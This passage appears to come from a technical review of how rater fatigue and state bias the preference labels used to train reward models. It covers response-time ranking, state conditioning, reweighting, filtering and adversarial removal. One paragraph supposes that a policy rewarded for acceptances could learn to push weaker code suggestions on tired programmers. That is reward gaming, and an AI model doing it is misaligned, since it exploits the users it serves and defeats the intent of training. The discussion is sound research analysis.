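Within each group, the method sorts comparisons from fastest to slowest. Let $s_j$ be the reward model's score for the chosen answer minus its score for the rejected one, in the comparison at position $j$. Training maximises the probability of the whole ranking:

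$$P(\text{ranking}) = \prod_{j} \frac{e^{s_j}}{1+\sum_{k \ge j} e^{s_k}}.$$

Each fraction is the chance that comparison $j$ comes next among those still unranked. The 1 in the denominator stands for an imaginary comparison with a score difference of zero. It is always ranked last, which pushes the model to score chosen answers above rejected ones. For a group with only one comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model. In a larger group, it also pushes the model to give fast choices a larger score difference than slow ones.

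Kaufmann and colleagues first tested this on simulated data, with 50 training comparisons per run. *ResponseRank* needed only 61% to 83% as many comparisons to match the accuracy of a Bradley–Terry model trained on all 50. It needed the most when a drift-diffusion model generated the response times. In that simulation, with all 50 comparisons, accuracy was 77.7% for *ResponseRank* and 76.3% for Bradley–Terry. Without grouping, *ResponseRank* fell to 69.9%, so comparing times across raters gave lower accuracy than ignoring them.

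These savings depend on response times that carried information about preference. A test with human response times went badly. It used MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 annotators compared AI answers, with four annotations per pair. The researchers trained reward models on one label per pair and scored them on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark.

| How the method ranked the comparisons | Benchmark score |
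|---|---|
| No ranking (Bradley–Terry) | 52.6% |
| At random | 47.7% |
| By response time | 47.2% |
| By the annotator's stated strength of preference | 53.2% |
| By agreement among the four annotators | 55.6% |

Ranking by response time did no better than ranking at random, and both did worse than the ordinary model. The 3-point gain in the language experiment isn't evidence that response times work, because it came from annotator agreement, which requires several people to label every pair. Feeding the agreement scores to a Bradley–Terry model gained only about half a point, so the ranking method seems to use them well.

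Within each annotator's labels, response time typically correlated at only −0.08 with agreement, but at 0.47 with text length. Annotators also had to rate the strength of their preferences, judge separate qualities and justify their choices, which added to the recorded time. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that a simpler task might give a better signal. They also suggest that some consistently fast annotators may have given poor labels. A method that treats faster responses as stronger preferences would count such labels among the strongest.

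### When caution changes within a session

Grouping by rater removes differences between people, and grouping by session also removes differences between one day and the next. Neither removes a change partway through a session. The drift-diffusion model gives these mean decision times for three pairs:

| Rater's caution | Strong preference, $v = 1$ | Weak preference, $v = 0.5$ | No preference, $v = 0$ |
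|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, $a = 1$ | 0.76 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Hurried, $a = 0.5$ | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

Within either row, stronger preferences lead to faster choices, as *ResponseRank* assumes, but this doesn't hold across rows. A hurried coin toss takes 0.25 units of time on average, while a careful choice based on a strong preference takes 0.76. If both come from the same session, the method will usually rank the coin toss as the stronger preference and train the model toward a larger score difference for it.

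The simulations couldn't reveal this problem. They represented slower and faster raters by multiplying all the times in a group by the same number, which leaves the order within the group unchanged. They also kept the boundary constant, so no simulated rater became both faster and less consistent during a session.

It would help to rank times only within smaller groups, such as blocks of ten or twenty consecutive labels, because a rater's caution has less time to change within a block. But smaller groups contain fewer useful comparisons. When Kaufmann and colleagues divided each annotator's MultiPref labels into 32 groups by text length, the share of comparisons that were alone in their group rose from 2% to 42%, and the response times for those comparisons were of no use. A rater's caution could also change suddenly in the middle of a block, for example when the rater notices that ten minutes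 remain.

Another option is to remove any general speed-up from the response times before ranking them. But raters also get faster through practice, and speed didn't predict agreement in the Setswana labels. Correcting for speed alone doesn't separate raters who have become more skilled from those who have become less careful.

Repeating pairs and recording response times can help show why raters' speed has changed. If practice has shortened reading, raters should answer faster but as consistently as before. If they have become less cautious, they should answer faster and less consistently. If they are taking in less evidence, they should answer more slowly and less consistently. The repeats should be far enough apart that raters don't remember their earlier choice, since memory would also make them fast and consistent.

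## Can a model be trained with the rater's state as an input?

If a developer knows which labels came from tired raters, they can include that information as an input when training the reward model. The model can then learn separate preferences for rested and tired raters, and the developer can score new answers using the rested raters' preferences. This is called conditioning on the rater's state. It requires good records of that state, and the closest experiments so far use mostly simulated people on tasks with a right answer.

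### Fitting a score that depends on state

Let $x$ be the prompt, $y$ the answer and $s$ the rater's state. The reward has two parts:

$$r(x, y, s) = r_0(x, y) + b(x, y, s)$$

Here $r_0$ is the score in a chosen reference state, such as rested, and $b$ is how much the score changes in any other state. In training, the Bradley–Terry model compares the two answers using the state recorded with each label. When the reward model scores the policy's answers, there is no rater, so the developer always sets $s$ to the reference state.

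Suppose answer A is better than answer B, but B is longer. Rested raters choose A 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 1. Tiredness adds 0.8 to the longer answer's score, so the difference shrinks to 0.2 and tired raters choose A only 55% of the time. If an ordinary reward model is trained on equal numbers of labels from rested and tired raters, A wins 64% of the comparisons and the model learns a difference of about 0.58. A model that also receives the rater's state $s$ can learn both differences, and it gives the correct value of 1 when $s$ is set to "rested".

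Developers can also drop the state term after training, but this gives the same result only if $b$ is zero in the reference state. Without that condition, training can move any amount from $b$ to $r_0$ without changing any predictions, so $r_0$ alone has no clear meaning. The result also depends on how $s$ is coded. If $s$ records hours worked above or below the average, dropping the term gives the preferences of a rater with average fatigue.

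### The precedent of screen position

Recommender systems, which choose videos or products to show people, have a similar problem. People click more on whatever is at the top of the screen, so a system trained on clicks can rate a video highly because of its position rather than its quality. A common solution is to train two components together. The main one takes the user and the video as input, and a small one takes the screen position. The sum of their outputs is the predicted log-odds of a click. When the system ranks new videos, engineers drop the position component or give it the same position for every video.

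For example, video A gets clicks 20% of the time in the top slot, and video B gets clicks 10% of the time in the fifth. Suppose moving a video from the fifth slot to the top triples its odds of a click. B would then get clicks 25% of the time in the top slot, so B is the better video. The system can learn the effect of the top slot because many videos appear in different slots for different users, and engineers can shuffle some results to make sure they do.

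This method is easiest to apply to acceptances. If hurry raises the log-odds of accepting any code suggestion by 0.5, a small component that receives only the rater's state can account for the increase. In comparisons, an equal boost to both answers' scores cancels out, so the component also needs features of the answers, such as their length. This is riskier because the component may then learn real differences in quality along with the effects of tiredness.

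A system also knows exactly where it put a video on the screen, while a rater's tiredness is usually a guess.

### When only tired raters judge one kind of prompt

Conditioning on the rater's state works only if raters judge comparable items in different states. Suppose a company sends all its medical prompts to the night shift, whose tired raters choose the longer answer 70% of the time. Each row below fits that result exactly.

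| Share of rested raters who would choose the longer answer | Effect of tiredness on the log-odds | Predicted share among tired raters |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0 | 70% |
| 60% | 0.44 | 70% |
| 50% | 0.85 | 70% |
| 40% | 1.25 | 70% |

A million more night-shift labels wouldn't help to choose between the rows. The model would still produce an output if the developer set $s$ to "rested", but that output would come from the model's assumptions.

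One possible assumption is that tiredness has the same effect on every kind of prompt. If both shifts label general prompts, and tiredness adds 0.6 to the log-odds of choosing the longer answer on those prompts, the model can subtract 0.6 from the log-odds for medical prompts. It would then predict that 56% of rested raters prefer the longer medical answer. But tired raters might skim medical answers more than recipes, or less because the stakes are higher. Either difference would make the prediction wrong, and the error could not be detected from the data.

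The remedy requires fairly few labels. With 400 independent medical comparisons from rested raters, the company could estimate those raters' preference to within about 5 percentage points. It could collect these labels routinely by assigning a small random share of every prompt type to every shift.

### A weak measure of state corrects very little

Hsu and colleagues' model for finding overworked doctors classified 57% of notes correctly. Suppose a developer has an equally accurate detector for tired raters, half the labels come from tired raters, and tiredness makes raters choose the longer answer 15 percentage points more often. Of the labels the detector marks as rested, 43% would come from tired raters. The bias in those labels would be about 6.5 points, compared with 7.5 points in the whole dataset, so setting $s$ to "rested" would remove only about a seventh of the bias.

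The measure should also be taken before the rater sees the item. Response time is a poor choice because it depends on the answers as well as the rater. If the developer set it to a high value for every pair to suggest careful rating, the model would treat every pair as if it were hard or long. Hours worked and time since the last break don't have this flaw, although both can still correlate with changes in which items arrive.

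### Tracking a rater's accuracy over time

Another approach is to estimate how reliable each person is at a given moment, whatever the reason. An early example is *A Probabilistic Framework to Learn from Multiple Annotators with Time-Varying Accuracy* (Donmez, Carbonell and Schneider, 2010), which uses a particle filter to keep many guesses about each annotator's current accuracy. After each label, the method gives more weight to the guesses that fit the evidence and shifts all of them slightly to allow for change. It then uses the estimates to choose whom to ask next. Donmez and colleagues report that this beat taking the majority vote of all annotators and tracked accuracy quite well without any known right answers.

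Jung and Lease later added evidence about workers' behaviour to such estimates, so that a company could send each task to someone likely to get it right. On public crowdsourcing data, their model improved predictions by 26% to 36%.

Methods that have no answer key have to rely on agreement. Bonald and Combes (2018), in *A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification*, estimate each labeller's error rate from how often others give the same answer to yes-or-no questions. If labeller $i$ is wrong with probability $p_i$, the best weight for that person's vote is

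$$w_i = \ln\frac{1 - p_i}{p_i}.$$

In a weighted vote, a labeller who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2 and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, so one good labeller can outvote five poor ones. Bonald and Combes give an example with 20 labellers, half of them always right and half guessing. They calculate that the error rate is at most about 8% with a simple majority vote and 0.7% with the right weights. They also describe a version of the method for error rates that change over time.

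The method assumes that raters make their mistakes independently, and a shared state breaks that assumption. If five rested raters are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, any two agree on 68% of answer pairs. Suppose that late in the shift all five pick the longer answer, which is the better one half the time. They then agree on every pair but are right on 50%, and a method based on agreement would estimate their accuracy at 100%.

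Raters can also sincerely hold preferences that most others don't share. Estimating accuracy from agreement would therefore give less weight to people with unusual tastes, mistaking a lasting trait for a temporary state such as fatigue.

### Deferring to an expert whose accuracy drifts

Learning to defer means training a system either to answer a case itself or to pass it to a person. Mou and colleagues extended this to experts whose accuracy changes during a session. The best rule is to pass on case $x$ at time $t$ when

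$$P_t(\text{expert is right} \mid x) \ge \max_y P(y \mid x),$$

where the right-hand side is the chance that the system's own best answer is correct. If the system is 88% sure about an X-ray, it should pass it to an expert who is right 92% of the time in the morning, but keep it if the expert's accuracy falls to 84% by late afternoon. Tracking the expert helps only when accuracy crosses the system's confidence like this. An expert who is always better, or always worse, calls for the same decision all day.

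The system uses a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one case to the next. For each case, the network receives the image or text and whether the expert's most recent answer was right. The system gets information about the expert only from the cases it passes on, so if it stops passing cases to a tired expert, it can't detect that the expert has recovered.

Mou and colleagues tested this on photographs, chest X-rays and tweets that might contain hate speech. They used simulated experts and a comparison system that ignored time.

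| Task | Pattern of the simulated expert's accuracy | Score ignoring time | Score with recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | CIFAR-10H worker 454 | 90.4% | 93.7% |
| Photographs | CIFAR-10H worker 1004 | 91.5% | 93.7% |
| Photographs | CIFAR-10H worker 54 | 93.9% | 94.8% |
| Chest X-rays | Trainee radiologists' week, general | AUC 0.792 | AUC 0.836 |
| Chest X-rays | Trainee radiologists' week, emergency | AUC 0.774 | AUC 0.806 |
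| Tweets | Steady decline | 90.7% | 92.1% |
| Tweets | Warm-up, then fatigue | 91.1% | 92.5% |
| Tweets | Improvement with practice | 93.0% | 93.9% |

The gains are consistent, but they mostly come from the system having learned in advance how the expert's accuracy changes over the sequence. In the photograph task, the simulated expert followed the same accuracy curve in training and testing. Without any information about whether the expert had been right, the network still gained 3.0, 2.1 and 0.9 points for the three workers, almost as much as before. A simpler version with a separate deferral rule for each position in the sequence did about as well as the recurrent network.

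The researchers also replayed the three workers' real answers and found similar gains of 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last could be chance. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the accuracy curves used in training came from those same answers, so the system had already learned when worker 454 would stop paying attention. In a real deployment, lapses would happen at new times. When the researchers added an unexpected 15-point drop lasting five images, the gain during the drop fell from 2.2 to 0.7 points for worker 1004 and from 0.9 to about 0.2 for worker 54.

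The X-ray experiment took its pattern of changing accuracy from a study of 117,402 reports by trainee radiologists, which measured how closely their drafts matched the final versions over the working week. Mou and colleagues scaled this pattern to the range of accuracy seen in real radiologists and found that the changes were too small to affect which cases the system should pass on. They then magnified the changes within each day, sixfold for the general group and threefold for the emergency group, until the expert's accuracy ranged from about 50% to 100%. This stress test, as they describe it, shows that the method can follow large swings in accuracy, but with the more realistic ones there was nothing for it to adjust.

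Using this with preference raters would require a steady supply of pairs for which the developer already knew the considered judgment. Without them, the system couldn't check whether a rater's last choice was right.

### Sending work to people who aren't tired

The tweet experiment borrowed its warm-up and fatigue curve from Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. In their model, an expert's accuracy depends on $\rho$, the number of cases the expert has handled so far. After a short warm-up, it follows

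$$w(\rho) = w_{\text{base}} + \frac{w_{\text{peak}} - w_{\text{base}}}{1 + e^{k(\rho - m)}}.$$

Accuracy falls from a peak to a base level. The parameter $m$ is the workload at which half of the fall has happened, and $k$ sets how sudden the fall is. In one example curve for a session of 200 images, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% after 10 images, falls to 85% at image 75 and levels off near 70%.

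Each case the system passes to the expert tires them a little, so passing on an easy case now can make the expert less accurate on a hard one later. Zhang and colleagues therefore train the system by reinforcement learning over whole sessions, with limits on the expert's workload. They measured accuracy across every split of the work between the system and the expert. Their method scored 74.0 on a set of everyday photographs, against 71.0 for the best existing method, and led by 0.9 to 1.5 points on the other three image sets.

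Zhang and colleagues simulated all the human answers and assumed severe fatigue. On the everyday photographs, the simulated experts' accuracy fell towards a floor of 40% to 50%, whereas fewer than 1% of the real CIFAR-10H workers declined by more than 10 points. The lead was 5 points with rapid fatigue, but 0.8 points when the simulated experts stayed accurate and each method was trained for that case.

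They also tried a curve from real mammogram readers, whose rate of correct recalls fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings, and their method again did best. However, the answers in this test were simulated, and readers in the much larger English trial kept finding cancers at the same rate. The model also assumes that every case is equally tiring and that nobody recovers during a session, even after a break.

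*Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning Using a Mood and Fatigue-Aware Recommender* (Mortágua, 2025) uses the rater's state to choose who labels each item. Active learning selects the items whose labels are expected to improve a model most. For each item, a recommender picks one of 30 simulated annotators based on their past accuracy, mood and fatigue. In the simulation, annotators begin to tire after 50 labels within two consecutive work periods and become more tired with every further 20. Each step lowers their accuracy by 2% in one set of tests and 4% in another.

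Taking mood and fatigue into account produced 37% more correct labels than using past accuracy alone in the first set and 42% more in the second. The accuracy of the trained models improved much less, by about 2.5% and 3.7%. Mortágua says the advantage is expected, because the recommender uses the same factors that the simulation uses to generate mistakes. The fatigue figures were also assumptions, because Mortágua found no measured values to use.

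The comparison also used a weak baseline. A selector based only on past accuracy keeps choosing the same few people, and the simulation updates their accuracy records only at the end of each day, so they may become very tired before the selection changes. A fairer baseline would rotate the work among annotators. Two consecutive periods contain 408 labels, so rotating among the nine best annotators would give each about 45, below the threshold of 50. The thesis doesn't test such a rotation, which would need no information about mood or fatigue.

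Assigning comparisons based on raters' fatigue conflicts with training a reward model with the rater's state as an input. If a company sends hard comparisons only to rested raters, it will have none from tired raters, so the model can't learn how tiredness affects judgments on hard comparisons. A company that wants to do both needs to keep assigning some items at random.

### Is a rested rater the right reference?

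In practice, the developer will have to choose the rater state at which the reward model scores answers. Choosing "rested" doesn't ensure considered judgment, because a rested rater can still have too little time or not know the subject. The start of a session is a particularly doubtful reference, because annotators are often still learning the task then, and the English mammogram readers gave fewer false alarms later on.

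The developer could instead set several inputs at once, for example to describe a rater who is rested, practised and not timed, but there may be few labels that meet all three conditions. If a fifth of labels meet each condition, and the conditions are unrelated, only 0.8% meet all three, or 800 out of 100,000. If every rater was timed, no labels meet all three, and the model has to extrapolate.

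A better way to choose $s$ is to have some raters judge a sample of pairs again with plenty of time and the information they need. The developer can then check which setting of $s$ best predicts those judgments. The best setting might be the second hour of a shift rather than the first. If no setting does clearly better than an ordinary reward model, there is little reason to condition on state.

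The right reference state also depends on whose needs the feedback expresses. An annotator judges answers on behalf of other people, whose needs don't depend on how tired the annotator is. But a programmer fixing a fault at 2 a.m. may prefer a two-line answer because the situation calls for one. Scoring every answer as if the user were rested and unhurried would discard that real preference along with any mistakes.

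If tired programmers accept more suggestions without checking them, a policy that is given the programmer's actual state and rewarded for acceptances could learn to offer its weaker suggestions when the programmer is tired. Developers could avoid this by letting state influence features that affect convenience, such as length, while judging correctness from later tests of the code.

### What measuring fatigue asks of workers

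Better measures of state tend to be more intrusive. Mortágua suggests that pupil size and heart rate could give more precise readings than asking annotators how they feel. Mou and colleagues warn that even a record of when someone was right or wrong could be used to monitor individual workers, and argue that companies should use it only to decide who handles a case. They also want experts to be able to overrule the system, because it will take over more of the decisions if it wrongly classifies someone as tired.

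Workers would have good reason to resist such a system or give it false signals. If the company pays by the task and sends less work to people who seem tired, they lose money by admitting they are tired. They may under-report tiredness or learn to type in a way that looks alert, and the measure will become less accurate as more depends on it. Software that timed each task already made Salomons feel forced to rush, and a fatigue score could add to that pressure.

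The company can get much of the useful information without watching anyone closely. It sets the timers and shift lengths, and its software records when a session began and how many items the rater has already seen. The reward model's input has to include when in the shift a label was given, such as the fifth hour, but not who gave it, so the company could remove names before training.

If those records show that labels get worse after four hours, the company could shorten the sessions. Conditioning on the rater's state would let it keep the long sessions and correct the labels afterwards. That may be cheaper, but the raters would be just as tired.

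## Can rater state be removed from training data or from a trained model?

Feedback metadata, such as timestamps, response times and session positions, is the easiest thing to remove. Deleting it prevents models from using it as an input, but changes nothing for a standard reward model, which receives only the prompt and the answers. The rater's state has already affected the labels, and deleting the metadata doesn't change them.

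Suppose rested raters prefer the more accurate of two answers, A, 70% of the time, and tired raters prefer it 50% of the time, on code and chat prompts alike. The company sends most code prompts to the late shift, so tired raters supply 80% of the code labels and 20% of the chat labels. A's share is then

$$\text{code: } 0.8 \times 50\% + 0.2 \times 70\% = 54\%, \qquad \text{chat: } 0.2 \times 50\% + 0.8 \times 70\% = 66\%.$$

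A reward model that fits these labels learns a score difference of about 0.16 on code and 0.66 on chat. The gap between the two comes only from who was on shift, though it could be mistaken for people caring less about accuracy in code.

The prompts can also reveal the deleted information. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this imputation, or inferring a hidden attribute from something associated with it. If the company collected equal numbers of code and chat labels, 80% of the tired raters' labels are about code, compared with 20% of the rested raters' labels. Guessing "tired" for every code prompt would therefore have an AUC of 0.8 without any timestamps. For correction models, the rater's own text may also contain traces of fatigue.

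Deleting metadata also makes the effects of rater state harder to detect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest using timestamps to estimate session lengths and breaks, and recent prompts to estimate how much distressing material each rater had seen. A developer can keep these records for audits without giving them to the model.

### Random assignment

If the company shuffles prompts across raters and shifts, tired raters will label about the same share of code as of chat. When they supply half of all labels, A wins 60% of comparisons on both kinds of prompt. The false difference between code and chat disappears, but A's share is still 10 points below the 70% that rested raters would give it. Shuffling doesn't make raters less tired, so to get closer to 70%, the company has to collect fewer labels from tired raters. If they supplied only 20% of the labels, A's share would be 66%.

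The company needs to randomise both who gets an item and when they see it. Shuffling items among raters doesn't help if the software always puts long prompts at the end of a session, and neither does shuffling the order within each session if the late shift receives different prompts. The company also can't let raters postpone items they don't like, as the simulated judge did with long cases.

A more thorough design has every rater judge every item. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), all 100 annotators rated the harm of all 150 prompts, so differences between prompts can't come from who rated them. That took 15,000 ratings. A company that wants one label per comparison could use as many labels to cover 15,000 comparisons.

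Random assignment needs no extra labels, but it has drawbacks. Medical prompts need raters who know some medicine, so the company can shuffle those prompts only among qualified people. Mixing topics may slow raters down, and spreading distressing prompts evenly exposes more people to them. Random assignment also has to be planned before collection, so it can't repair an old dataset.

### Reweighting

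A developer can reweight existing data by giving each label a weight equal to the share its group should have, divided by the share it actually has. To balance tired and rested raters on code prompts, where tired raters gave 80% of the labels, each label from a tired rater gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625 and each label from a rested rater gets 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. On chat prompts, the weights are reversed.

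| Weighting | A's share on code | A's share on chat | Effective labels per 1,000 code labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | 54% | 66% | 1,000 |
| Half tired, half rested | 60% | 60% | 640 |
| Rested only | 70% | 70% | 200 |

The last column shows how much precision each method loses. Unequal weights make an estimate less precise, so after balancing, 1,000 code labels give an estimate about as precise as 640 equally weighted ones would. Balancing gives 60%, the same as random assignment, which is still 10 points below 70%. Giving tired labels no weight closes that gap but leaves only 200 code labels.

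Recommender systems use a similar method, inverse propensity scoring, because people can only click on items they were shown. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization with IPS-Weighted BPR and Self-Normalized Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that when an item is unlikely to be shown, each click on it gets a large weight and can dominate the estimate. The same would happen if only 2% of the code labels came from rested raters. Balancing would give each of those labels a weight of 25, and 1,000 labels would be worth about as much as 78 equally weighted ones.

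Reweighting also depends on knowing who was tired. If the guesses were as weak as those of the classifier for physicians' notes, reweighting would shrink the false difference between code and chat only from 12 percentage points to about 11.8. Shift records would work far better, although a rater can be tired at the start of a shift.

The weights can introduce a new bias if tired and rested raters saw different items within a category. If the few code prompts that reached rested raters were unusually easy, giving those labels four times the weight would make the whole dataset look easier. The developer could balance easy and hard code prompts separately, but each further split leaves fewer labels from rested raters in each group.

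### Filtering by speed or consistency

Dropping every tired rater's labels has the effect shown in the "rested only" row. But developers usually don't know who was tired, so they filter out unusually fast labels or raters who seem inconsistent, although speed and inconsistency also have other causes.

A pharmacist may see within seconds that an answer recommends a dangerous dose, while other raters take two minutes to look it up. A filter that removes the fastest tenth of labels would remove the pharmacist's label before theirs, and one that removes slow labels would remove hard comparisons.

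Filtering by consistency can also distort the preferences that remain. Suppose raters judge every pair twice, and the developer keeps only the pairs on which a rater made the same choice both times. If raters choose A 70% of the time, and the two choices are independent, they choose A twice in 49% of cases and B twice in 9%. Among the labels that survive, A's share is

$$\frac{0.49}{0.49 + 0.09} \approx 84\%.$$

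The filter doubles the Bradley–Terry score difference, from about 0.85 to 1.69, though no rater's preference has changed. It also discards half of the pairs on which raters are evenly split, but only about 10% of those on which they choose A 95% of the time, so the reward model gets fewer close comparisons to learn from and raters seem surer than they were.

Filtering out inconsistent people instead of inconsistent pairs requires many repeats per person. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. In their example, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. It's a cheap way to estimate the whole group's consistency, but 20 repeats are too few to measure one person's reliably. Someone who would repeat a choice 68% of the time in the long run could easily score anywhere from 50%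 to 85%. A strict cutoff would therefore exclude many ordinary raters by chance.

A safer approach is to have people review flagged raters before removing them. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) describes this process for a dataset of safety ratings. Software flagged raters for patterns such as very short working times or high inconsistency. Reviewers then checked each flagged rater's record by hand, including whether the inconsistencies had a reasonable explanation. Manual review takes longer, but it gives experts who work quickly a chance of staying in the dataset.

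### How many harm verdicts did filtering change?

Filtering probably changed fewer verdicts than the 18.6% that Ghafouri and colleagues report in their abstract.

The figure comes from a simulation with the PluriHarms ratings. For each of the 150 prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators and took their majority verdict, using 50 out of 100 as the threshold for harm. They drew from all annotators, from the more consistent half, and from the less consistent half. Compared with using all annotators, using only the more consistent half flipped the verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half flipped it on 11.

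The paper doesn't explain how it gets 18.6% from these counts. The 17 and 11 add up to 28, which is 18.7% of 150. If that is the source, the headline figure combines the results of two opposite filters. Removing the inconsistent annotators flipped 17 prompts, or about 11%.

The abstract also presents the 13-point difference between the two halves as the effect of filtering, but removing one half would move the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points.

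Even 11% may be high for ordinary data, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose borderline prompts, aiming for 64% of them to fall in the middle three of 11 harm levels. A small change in the average rating is more likely to reclassify a prompt near the threshold than one that nearly everyone considers harmless.

The filter may also remove careful ratings. The annotators in this analysis didn't rate the same prompt twice. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped prompts by theme, such as privacy, and divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation expected in a random set of that person's ratings. By this measure, someone who rates every privacy prompt about 60 looks consistent, while someone who gives an innocent privacy question 10 and a request to stalk a neighbour 95 looks inconsistent, even if they chose both ratings carefully and would give the same ones next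 week.

This is a serious weakness because Li and colleagues generated the prompts to range from benign to clearly harmful, so a good rater should score requests about the same theme differently. Filtering by this measure could favour people who react to the topic over people who read the request.

The filter would also exclude more permissive opinions than strict ones, even though it may not exclude any particular demographic group. The less consistent half of the raters gave lower harm ratings, so dropping them makes the dataset stricter. Some of those lower ratings may have come from people who weren't paying attention, but others may reflect real disagreement. Harm ratings also vary with traits that, unlike fatigue, aren't temporary states. Li and colleagues found that annotators with more education tended to rate prompts as less harmful, while those with more experience of online abuse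 rated them as more harmful.

### Relabelling without choosing the answer

A company can ask rested raters to rejudge items that have suspect labels, rather than just discarding the labels. In the example, replacing the 800 labels from tired raters among the 1,000 code labels would bring A's share to 70% and keep every item. This would require 800 new labels, so the company might relabel only the most important comparisons.

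The decision to check a label must not depend on which answer the rater chose. Suppose a reviewer rechecks only the tired labels that favour B, because B looks like a mistake. Half of the tired raters' labels already favour A and stay as they are. Rested raters then change 70% of the other half to A, so A's share of these labels becomes

$$50\% + 0.7 \times 50\% = 85\%.$$

That's above the rested raters' 70%, and further from it than 60% would be. The company can avoid this if it selects labels by shift or time since the last break, or relabels a random sample.

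Sometimes a judgment can be checked without asking another person. If a programmer accepts code in a hurry, automated tests can later check whether it works. But tests replace only the part of the judgment they can measure, and a programmer may reject working code because it is hard to read.

### What has worked for length and flattery?

If tired raters favour long answers, developers could leave the labels unchanged and try to make the reward model ignore length. Researchers have recently done plenty of work on removing such features from reward models, but the experiments described here targeted features of the text, mostly length, style and sycophancy, and none tested rater state.

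*RewardExplainer* (2026) first looks for superficial features, such as length, that a reward model seems to favour. It then rewrites the rejected answer to include one of those features and trains the reward model to keep preferring the answer that people chose. This could teach the model that length alone doesn't make an answer good, but the method relies on the original label being right. If a tired rater wrongly rejected the accurate answer, the method would lengthen it and train the model to reject it again.

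*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) finds neurons in the reward model associated with five kinds of surface bias and alters their activity when the model scores an answer, leaving the training data unchanged. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tests a training method on data with sycophantic phrases added by the researchers, and reports that the method reduced their influence. In both cases, the researchers had to choose the biases in advance, which developers can't yet do for the biases of tired raters.

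Removing one feature can also push a policy towards another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty on length. With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and that test would have missed the damage.

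Balancing the data can also reduce a reward model's accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in one dataset. The reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing. Another team found a drop of only 3.2 points with the same method and dataset, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Some drop makes sense, since longer answers are sometimes better.

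Lamparth and colleagues classified 30 published works on reducing reward bias and found that none reported enough evidence to confirm that it had removed a bias without creating another. They also proved that no test on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction has done this, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer, because a policy trained on the corrected reward will write different answers from those in the test. A developer who removes tired raters' preference for length should therefore train a policy on the corrected reward and check the accuracy, confidence and sycophancy of its answers as well as their length.

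### Adversarial removal

Adversarial training tries to hide the rater's state from the reward model's scoring. An encoder turns the prompt and answers into an internal representation, which the model uses to calculate scores. A second network, the adversary, tries to predict the rater's state from that representation, and the encoder learns to make it fail. For rater state, the objective could be

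$$\min_{f,\,r}\ \max_{a}\ \Big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}(f, r) - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{state}}(f, a)\Big].$$

Here $f$ is the encoder, $r$ produces the score, and $a$ is the adversary. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ is the error in predicting which answer the rater chose, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{state}}$ is the adversary's error in predicting the rater's state. The adversary is trained to reduce $\mathcal{L}_{\text{state}}$, while the encoder is trained to reduce $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}$ and increase $\mathcal{L}_{\text{state}}$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the encoder is trained to hide the state. A common way to train both is gradient reversal, which flips the sign of the adversary's gradient before it reaches the encoder.

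Yang, Yang and colleagues (*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, 2026) use gradient reversal in a reward model for a different purpose. They split the representation into two parts and calculate the score from only one. An adversary is trained to predict preferences from the unused part, which pushes useful information into the part that produces the score. They report that the resulting models were less sensitive to length and sycophancy. However, the method does not identify biases that raters share. If tired raters reliably choose longer answers, length helps to predict their labels just as quality does.

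An adversary that predicts the rater's state has a different problem, because the reward model's input contains no timestamp and the state has to be predicted from the prompt and answers. In the running example, the best predictor is whether the prompt is about code, since most code prompts went to tired raters. To make the adversary fail, the encoder has to remove that information.

This can erase real judgment. Suppose tiredness has no effect on the labels, and raters prefer the more concise answer 80% of the time on code but only 40% of the time on chat. If code and chat have equal numbers of labels, a reward model that can no longer distinguish them after this training would predict 60% for both. It would then score the concise answer higher in chat, where raters usually prefer the detailed one.

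Random assignment prevents this, but it also makes the penalty ineffective. If tired and rested raters see the same mix of prompts and answers, the adversary can't do better than chance, so A's share stays at 60% instead of 70%.

The developer could also include which answer won in the adversary's input. If tired raters choose longer answers more often, the winner's length helps predict whether the rater was tired, so the encoder would learn to remove information about length. That could reduce the bias, but the reward model would also be unable to favour a long answer when a question needs one.

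### Why the trade-off is hard to avoid

He and colleagues prove a version of this problem for methods that remove linear traces of an attribute. Such methods make the average representation the same for both groups, here tired and rested raters. Suppose a method has done this separately within code and within chat, and call the remaining averages $m_{\text{code}}$ and $m_{\text{chat}}$. Since code makes up 80% of the tired labels and 20% of the rested ones, the overall difference between the two groups is

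$$(0.8\,m_{\text{code}} + 0.2\,m_{\text{chat}}) - (0.2\,m_{\text{code}} + 0.8\,m_{\text{chat}}) = 0.6\,(m_{\text{code}} - m_{\text{chat}}).$$

To remove this overall difference as well, the method has to make code and chat look the same on average. A method that removes only the overall difference can also leave signs of the rater's state within each kind of prompt.

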